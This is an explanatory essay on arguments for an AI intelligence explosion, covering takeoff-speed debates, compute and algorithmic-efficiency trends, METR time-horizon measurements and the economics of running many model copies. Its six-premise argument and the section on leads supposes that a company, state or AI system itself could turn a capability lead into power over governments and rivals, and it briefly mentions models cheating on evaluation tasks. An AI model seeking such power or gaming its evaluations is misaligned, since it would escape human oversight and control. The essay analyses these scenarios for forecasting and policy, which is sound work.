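# Arguments that AI could become very powerful quickly, and how its gains could compound

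## What the argument claims and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described such a process in 1959, and for most of the time since, it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and a few AI theorists. Companies now plan around a version of it. OpenAI has announced the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still want governments to start preparing now.

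The explosion is one part of a longer argument. Its proponents hold that AI could go from useful to overwhelmingly capable within months or a few years, and that whoever controls the resulting systems, or the systems themselves, could then overpower governments and rivals. "Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People who say they accept or reject "the argument" often have different parts of it in mind.

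### Compute, training and efficiency

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which the network processes a huge quantity of data and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its answers. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, as do the smaller experiments researchers run to test ideas before committing to a full training run.

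Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a model this year with 100 units of compute. Next year it has 450 units, and its researchers have found methods that match the old model's performance with a third of the compute. Each unit now does the work of three, so the new training run is equivalent to 450 × 3 = 1,350 of the old units. Effective compute has grown 13.5-fold, although physical compute has grown only 4.5-fold.

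Those growth rates are close to real ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that training efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. Together, these increase effective compute more than tenfold a year. Effective compute is an input, so this does not mean that models become ten times as capable each year. How much another tenfold increase improves their abilities has to be measured separately.

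### Speed, shape and power

When advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves are different questions. A person could expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later, or human-level AI next year and then thirty years of modest gains. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that human-level AI might take a long time but that superintelligence would follow quickly, because the first step looked much harder than the second. The two questions are not fully independent, though. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff speed, built for the funder Open Philanthropy, also had implications for when advanced AI would arrive.

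Fast change also differs from discontinuous change, because it passes through the intermediate levels quickly instead of skipping them. The LessWrong forum discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example, roughly as follows. Suppose human workers produce 1 unit of output a year, and AI that substitutes perfectly for them triples its output annually. In the year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, total output rises from 2 to 4, its first doubling within a single year. Four years before that year began, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit and total output was about 1.01. Total output therefore almost doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. AI output grows without a jump, but still goes from about one per cent of human output to three times human output in five years.

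The distinction between capability and power matters most for the end of the argument. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Power is the ability to change the world despite obstacles, including other people's resistance. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with vaccines. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay before anyone gets a dose, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He added that this holds only until some AI can get around the bureaucracy. Much of the disagreement about AI and power is about how large that exception is.

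### Six premises

Written out in steps, the full argument runs as follows.

1. The inputs to AI are growing fast. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both rise by large factors every year, and will go on rising for long enough to matter.
2. AI can take over AI research. Systems will come to do most or all of the work of proposing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI.
3. The resulting loop more than pays for itself. Better AI does more research, the research yields better AI, and the gains from each round outrun the growing difficulty of finding the next ones.
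4. Bottlenecks do not stop it. Shortages of experimental compute and data, long training runs, and tasks that resist automation slow the loop by less than the growing research effort speeds it up.
5. Gains spread to hardware and industry. AI accelerates the design and production of chips, and later of robots, factories and technology in general.
6. A lead in capability becomes power. Whoever is ahead, whether a company, a state or an AI system, can turn the lead into control over others before they catch up or react.

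The claim that the feedback loop sustains itself is separate from the claim that it faces no bottlenecks. A field can have plenty of good ideas left to find and still stall because nobody has the computers to test them. The two claims also rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

Few conclusions need all six. If ability keeps tracking effective compute as it has so far, growing inputs alone will make AI much more capable in a few years. If AI also takes over a good share of the research, progress speeds up, though perhaps only once. The pace might double and then hold steady because the feedback loop fades out, which would make the trend steeper without causing an explosion.

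A software intelligence explosion would come from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. It requires automated research, a feedback loop in which each improvement leads to a larger one, and no bottleneck tight enough to stop it. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

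MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a different conclusion, a century of technological progress in under a decade, and the short version of their case uses different premises. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The total cognitive labour of AI systems, by their estimate, grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total is comparable to the human one, overall research effort has to surge. The argument requires that inputs keep growing and that AI can stand in for scientists generally, but it could hold even if the software loop petered out. They expect much less acceleration in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

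In every version of the argument, overpowering governments depends on both turning capability into power and having a lead over rivals. If all the major developers went through the same explosion in capability in the same few months, each would be vastly more capable but none would be dominant. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals if it chose to. Speed matters mainly because a few months' head start produces a larger lead when capabilities improve faster.

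### From Good to Christiano

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The better-known statement is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. Good finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to the prefatory note reproduced in *Good 1964*. The published paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent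 machine early, so the paper was not mainly a warning, though the famous passage adds that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The word "unquestionably" is unjustified without a further assumption. By definition, the machine could design better machines than people could, but its successor might be only slightly better, and the gains might shrink with each generation. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields a corresponding increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

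The first long public debate over these arguments took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They met again for a live debate in June 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and compares it to compound interest. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gains the same amount each year, so total returns grow linearly (y = mt). If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, returns grow exponentially (dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)). Yudkowsky claimed that once a system is improving itself, growth should either peter out or shoot upward ("go FOOM"), and that only an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns would give a gentle path in between.

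A reader objected in the post's comments that m can take any value. The reader was right about the equation, since money growing at 2% a year also compounds, but too slowly to be called an explosion. Yudkowsky did not claim to have mathematics that would predict the trajectory, and he deliberately made only qualitative predictions.

Hanson accepted that machine intelligence would bring very fast growth, but expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single project far ahead of the rest. This depended largely on whether improvements in one system would carry over to others. Yudkowsky thought AI designs were too dissimilar for that, while Hanson expected them to converge. A later scoring of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, sides with Hanson on this point, since the field settled on neural networks and largely on one type, the transformer. It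 also faults Yudkowsky for holding that algorithms matter far more than compute. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing. Yudkowsky did better in expecting AI to arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains. Overall, the paper judges that Hanson was probably a little ahead. The outcomes of these side predictions don't show whether a loop of self-improvement would sustain itself.

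In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the disagreement as one about the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence, and sketched three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", millions of copies of a genius accomplish only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made. In an "intelligence combustion", roughly Hanson's view, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy until it doubles every year or even every month. In an "intelligence explosion", one system quickly and vastly improves itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

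Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by duration. As the research group AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense involves rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year world output takes about 23 years to double. A takeoff lasting five years would be moderate on Bostrom's scale but could easily be slow on Christiano's.

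Christiano's case has two steps. The first is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so a slightly worse version of very powerful AI will come first. The second is that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world, because it would bring almost as much growth and military capability. Yudkowsky's 2021 reply mostly disputed the second step. He argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have hardly any of the effect. For example, a nearly critical nuclear pile did exist an hour before the first critical one, but it produced next to no power.

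Events since then have partly matched Christiano's view. Chan and colleagues report that AI well short of superintelligence now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. However, world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky had predicted that output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, so the economic record does not yet show which view is right. The forecasting models do not settle the question either. The framework behind Davidson's work, as *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes it, assumes that capabilities rise continuously with compute and research.

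### From a self-rewriting program to an automated laboratory

In 2008 another reader of *Hard Takeoff* suspected that a working AI's code would be short and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections. The reader thought such an AI might gain little by rewriting itself but could still build a better successor. This is quite close to how things turned out. A modern model's abilities come largely from numbers set during training, and improving them takes new data, new training methods and new training runs, which are the work of a research organisation.

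Toner and colleagues, reporting on an expert workshop in July 2025, divide AI development into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding how to allocate compute, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and assembling datasets. AI can take over these tasks piece by piece, so there doesn't need to be a single moment when a program comes to understand its own design.

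In Chan and colleagues' version, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. At version k, the improver I uses feedback Φ to turn a target X into its next version, so that X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]. Ordinary improvement changes the model or the tools around it, while recursive self-improvement, in the paper's strict sense, begins when the improver itself also gets better. For example, a model that learns to find faults in training code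 may well become better at producing the next model, whereas one that learns to write better essays probably doesn't.

The laboratory picture makes it easier for the process to begin, because partial automation already helps. It also adds possible bottlenecks, such as three-month training runs, that a program editing its own source code would not face. In the old dispute about local growth, it falls between the two sides, since a company with a giant stock of chips is much bigger than the lone project Yudkowsky imagined and much smaller than Hanson's world economy. The participants with strong views at the 2025 workshop mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress toward very high automation and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will necessarily lead the camps to agree, because each starts from different assumptions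 about how AI research works.

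## How fast computing power and algorithms are improving

The argument from growing inputs does not depend on a feedback loop. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both keep growing at their present pace for three more years, developers will train models with thousands of times today's effective compute, even if humans still do all the research. The argument's weak points are that algorithmic progress is poorly measured and that money and chips may run short.

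### Chips, money and training runs

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The compute behind the top models has grown about 10,000-fold over that period. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Growth since 2010 has been only slightly slower, and Epoch AI attributes most of it to higher spending.

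Higher spending still accounts for most of the growth in training compute, about three quarters on a logarithmic scale. The cost of training rises 3.5× a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2× a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured rate. Some of the spending pays for longer runs, since Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year. Chips have also improved unevenly. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

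The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly than the biggest training runs do. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the total supply because their revenue and funding let them take a larger share of it.

Training compute is also a poor guide to which model is best. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That is less than a fifth of the figure for Grok 4, an older and weaker model. The Claude models' better performance must come from something other than the size of the training run, and better algorithms and data are the obvious candidates.

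### Measuring better algorithms

Most studies of algorithmic efficiency compare old and new methods in pretraining, the initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They focus on pretraining because prediction error falls smoothly with compute and is easy to compare across years. The gains come from changes such as removing duplicated text from the training data and better balancing model size against the amount of data.

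The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is by Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.8× a year, and it is the source of the common "threefold a year" figure. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of such gains. The individual innovations they tested at small scale, together with others from the literature, explained less than a 100-fold improvement over the same eleven years, or about 1.5× a year. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

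An algorithm's efficiency gain is hard to express as one number when it depends on scale. Suppose two methods have the same error at one unit of compute, but as compute C grows, the old method's error falls as C^(−a) and the new method's as C^(−b), with b slightly larger than a. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^(b/a), so the efficiency gain is C^(b/a − 1). If b is 10% larger than a, the gain is about 4 in a run of a million units and about 16 in a run of a trillion, and careful researchers could report either number. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from bigger computers, and would shrink if compute stopped growing.

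Another approach tracks the price of running a model that achieves a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It captures improvements that pretraining studies miss, including better training after the initial phase, but the price can also fall for reasons other than better software. If it fell tenfold in a year, cheaper chips would account for about 1.5× of that, and the remaining 6.7× would combine better software with any cut in the seller's profit margin. A small, cheap model may have learned from the outputs of a large, expensive one, whose cost is not included in the price. Benchmark questions can leak into training data, which makes a high score cheaper without making the model better at anything else.

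*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli distinguishes doing the same tasks with less compute from doing tasks that no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. A single efficiency figure combines the two. The distinction matters because a thousand copies of a weak model may not be able to do what one strong model can. Pretraining studies also cover a shrinking part of the field. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, and from letting models use more compute while they work on an answer.

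### One year of combined growth

If compute grows 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. At that rate, it grows 225× in two years and about 3,400× in three.

Uncertainty about efficiency also compounds. If efficiency improves 1.5× a year instead of 3×, effective compute grows 7.5-fold in one year and about 420-fold in three, and the three-year total is an eighth of what it would be at 3×. That is still a very large change, so the argument from growing inputs holds at either rate. The disagreement matters more for estimating how much of AI progress comes from software. On a logarithmic scale, software contributes 41% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency triples each year, and 20% if it rises by half. Because compute and algorithms improved together, their contributions are hard to separate in the historical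 record.

These calculations take the pace of research as given, so they leave out any speed-up from AI doing the research. METR set out to measure that speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### From inputs to the length of tasks

The time horizon is the most widely used measure of what AI models can do in units a layman can follow. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with 50% probability. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

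METR collected well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. A model then attempts every task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a convenient form, the curve is

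p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon, since p = 1/2 when t = h. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × 4^(−1/k). With k = 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of only two hours.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a programmer working on familiar code.

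From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and found a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, or 6.9-fold growth a year. Compared with 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, this faster rate implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute has gone with roughly a fivefold increase in the horizon. This is only a ratio between two trends, one of which is uncertain. If the ratio held and effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year, the horizon would still grow about fourfold a year, doubling about every six months.

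Other measures also show a recent acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without the technique. The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially, though both cover largely the same models. Whether ability "grows exponentially" therefore depends on the scale used, and the argument should not rely much on the word.

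### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more robust than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

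Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed that range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the measured acceleration in time horizons may come from the tasks and not from the models.

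It probably doesn't explain the progress since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of 2026. In January Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. By November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from 5 hours to about 40 is three doublings in less than a year, all beyond the flat stretch. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is loose.

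Earlier forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that models would handle a month of software work, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027 if the faster trend held. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach 167 hours by that date even at the old doubling time of 196 days.

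Estimates of the longest time horizons have become very imprecise, though. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly all of METR's tasks, so there were too few hard ones to show where its limit was. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time, since each human attempt at a week-long task takes a week of an expert's work.

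In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, whose answers no program can check. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's own use, and the staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the way developers now train models, by rewarding correct answers. This works best in coding and mathematics, and less well for choosing a research direction, where there is no quick and certain way to tell whether the choice was right.

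### Money, chips and electricity

At current growth rates, spending is the nearest limit on the growth of computing power. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, spending must grow about 1.7× a year for chip sales, measured in computing power, to keep growing 2.5× a year. Spending would then reach nearly $5 trillion a year in three years. For the whole supply of computing power to grow 5× a year, matching the growth of frontier training runs, spending would have to grow 3.4× a year and reach about $38 trillion in the third year, around a third of the world economy's current annual output.

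So far the leading laboratories have avoided this problem by taking compute from the rest of the market. A company whose compute grows 5× a year while the total grows 2.5× doubles its share annually. If it started with a tenth of the world's AI compute, it would have all of the world's supply in a little over three years. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' compute growth to track total chip production more closely within a few years. They could still enlarge individual training runs for a while by giving each run more of the chips they own, which would leave fewer for customers and smaller experiments.

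Growth from longer training runs will also end soon. A run stops making economic sense beyond about nine months, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. Without the 1.4× a year from longer runs, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

Electricity and construction limit the growth of single sites more than the growth of total computing power. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies that capacity at the largest site will grow a little over 2× a year. A developer that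 wants to increase its training compute 5× a year has to spread a training run across several sites. Since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, companies have already decided much of what will exist in 2028.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends on its dashboard to continue through 2030. Bengio and colleagues are less committed, and consider it plausible that shortages of energy or training data slow progress before then, that it continues at its current rate, or that it speeds up sharply. Much of the practical difference lies in how long a given gain takes to arrive:

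| Growth per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, efficiency 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Compute 2.5×, efficiency 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 years |
| Compute 2.5×, efficiency 1.5× | 3.75× | 5.2 years |
| Compute flat, efficiency 3× | 3× | 6.3 years |

Halving the growth of compute delays the 1,000-fold gain by about ten months. The bottom row probably overstates progress, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms and because some of the gains from those algorithms depend on scale. Even so, a slowdown in chips would stretch a few years into decades only if it were severe or came with a slowdown in algorithms.

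### Benchmarks and real work

A more serious challenge is that the time horizon may be a poor measure of how well AI can do real work. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate ordinary jobs, because the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that no program can score. When METR's researchers judged the models' work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, the models did substantially worse.

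In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Naam compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success. METR-style estimates, derived from each model's score on the Epoch index, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

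The ratio of 133 partly reflects a comparison between different models, so 33 is the fairer number. Even 33 depends on the demanding 80% threshold. If a tenth of the jobs that staff hand to an AI are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, the AI must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and only short tasks will meet that standard. Naam acknowledges this objection, and also that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison.

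A constant gap would matter much less than a growing one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons also doubled every 131 days, they would reach each benchmark length about 22 months late. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, more compute and better algorithms will keep producing models that excel at checkable tasks, but their usefulness in messy work will rise far more slowly. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is widening, but they are a good reason not to treat a date on METR's trend line as the date when research will be automated.

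## Why AI abilities might jump: copies, spare computing power and thresholds

What AI does can change suddenly even if the inputs to it grow smoothly. People who expect a sudden change usually give one or more of three reasons. A developer can run a newly trained model in millions of copies. Someone may discover an important algorithm when there are already a huge number of chips to run it. And a small improvement may push AI past a threshold where it becomes far more useful. None of these requires a feedback loop, but each would make one start faster.

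### Copying a trained model

The copying argument has three premises. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The finished model is a file, which its developer can duplicate at almost no cost. The chips that trained it can also run the copies. So soon after one AI system can do a job, an enormous number of copies can be doing it. A human workforce can't grow this quickly, because each new worker needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling.

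Epoch AI estimated the size of such a workforce in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). It divided the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) OpenAI could generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips to run its models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages was 20 trillion, and combining the two estimates gave 19 trillion.

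The number of tokens equivalent to a person's workday is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million workers. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of human work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it applies only to tasks that the model can do.

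Chan and colleagues use the same method to get their figure of "millions of top human researchers". They divide 10^13 tokens a day by 5 × 10^5, the average number of tokens that models produced on AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

The token count measures how much the models wrote during such a run, not whether they did as well as a top researcher. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as today's models. If it needed 100 times as much for a day's research, the 20 million would fall to 200,000. If the developer also kept nine tenths of its inference chips for paying customers, 20,000 would remain. That is still about twice the roughly 10,000 people, including non-researchers, whom Epoch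 AI counted at all the frontier laboratories together. So the copying argument holds even under much more pessimistic assumptions, but the copies might outnumber the laboratories' staff by only a small multiple.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, its 7 million AI workers would have become 32 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. An agent that runs around the clock works the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts a day.

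As inference gets cheaper, the same budget can run more copies of an AI. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If research work followed the same trend, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many automated researchers in less than two years. It would take longer with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the saving comes from better hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

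Even so, 7 million extra workers would make little difference to a world workforce hundreds of times larger, but they would far outnumber the people working in AI research. Copying could therefore transform AI research well before it had much effect on the economy.

### Speed and shared learning

Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Speed also helps with work that can't be split among more people, such as a proof in which each step depends on the one before. A model running at 50 times human speed would get through almost a year of such thinking in a week. The forecast assumes specialised inference chips and big further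 gains in efficiency.

Developers also don't have to teach the copies one by one. A human researcher who learns a useful technique must explain it to colleagues, and some of them won't understand it. If a developer trains the technique into a model, every copy has it as soon as the new version is running. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that new copies can start with the same notes and context, and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell thinks this could greatly increase, in one step, the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

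But copying alone does not make progress discontinuous. In the month before a developer has a model that can do a researcher's job, it has a slightly worse model and can already run millions of copies of it. Total useful work jumps only if the slightly worse model was nearly useless. The copying argument therefore depends on a threshold of ability below which models are nearly useless. Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about the underlying question of how much the precursors of a technology can do.

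### Why a million copies are not a million researchers

Many mediocre researchers may not add up to one genius. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons why progress might be faster than their model implies. If quality matters that much, a developer gains less from running more copies of a mediocre model and more from training a better one.

Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's work or crowd into the same few promising projects. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the diminishing returns from this the "stepping on toes effect". Suppose each doubling of the workforce makes discovery 1.5 times as fast. Ten doublings make the workforce about 1,000 times as large, but discovery only about 58 times as fast (1.5^10). Economists usually write the effect as an exponent on the size of the workforce, and this exponent helps to determine whether a feedback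 loop keeps accelerating.

Under that formula, enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. In Trammell's model, effective research input is either the total research labour or the amount that existing methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller, so any labour beyond what those methods can handle is wasted.

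Some parts of AI research have to happen in sequence. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but do not shorten any of them. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1.

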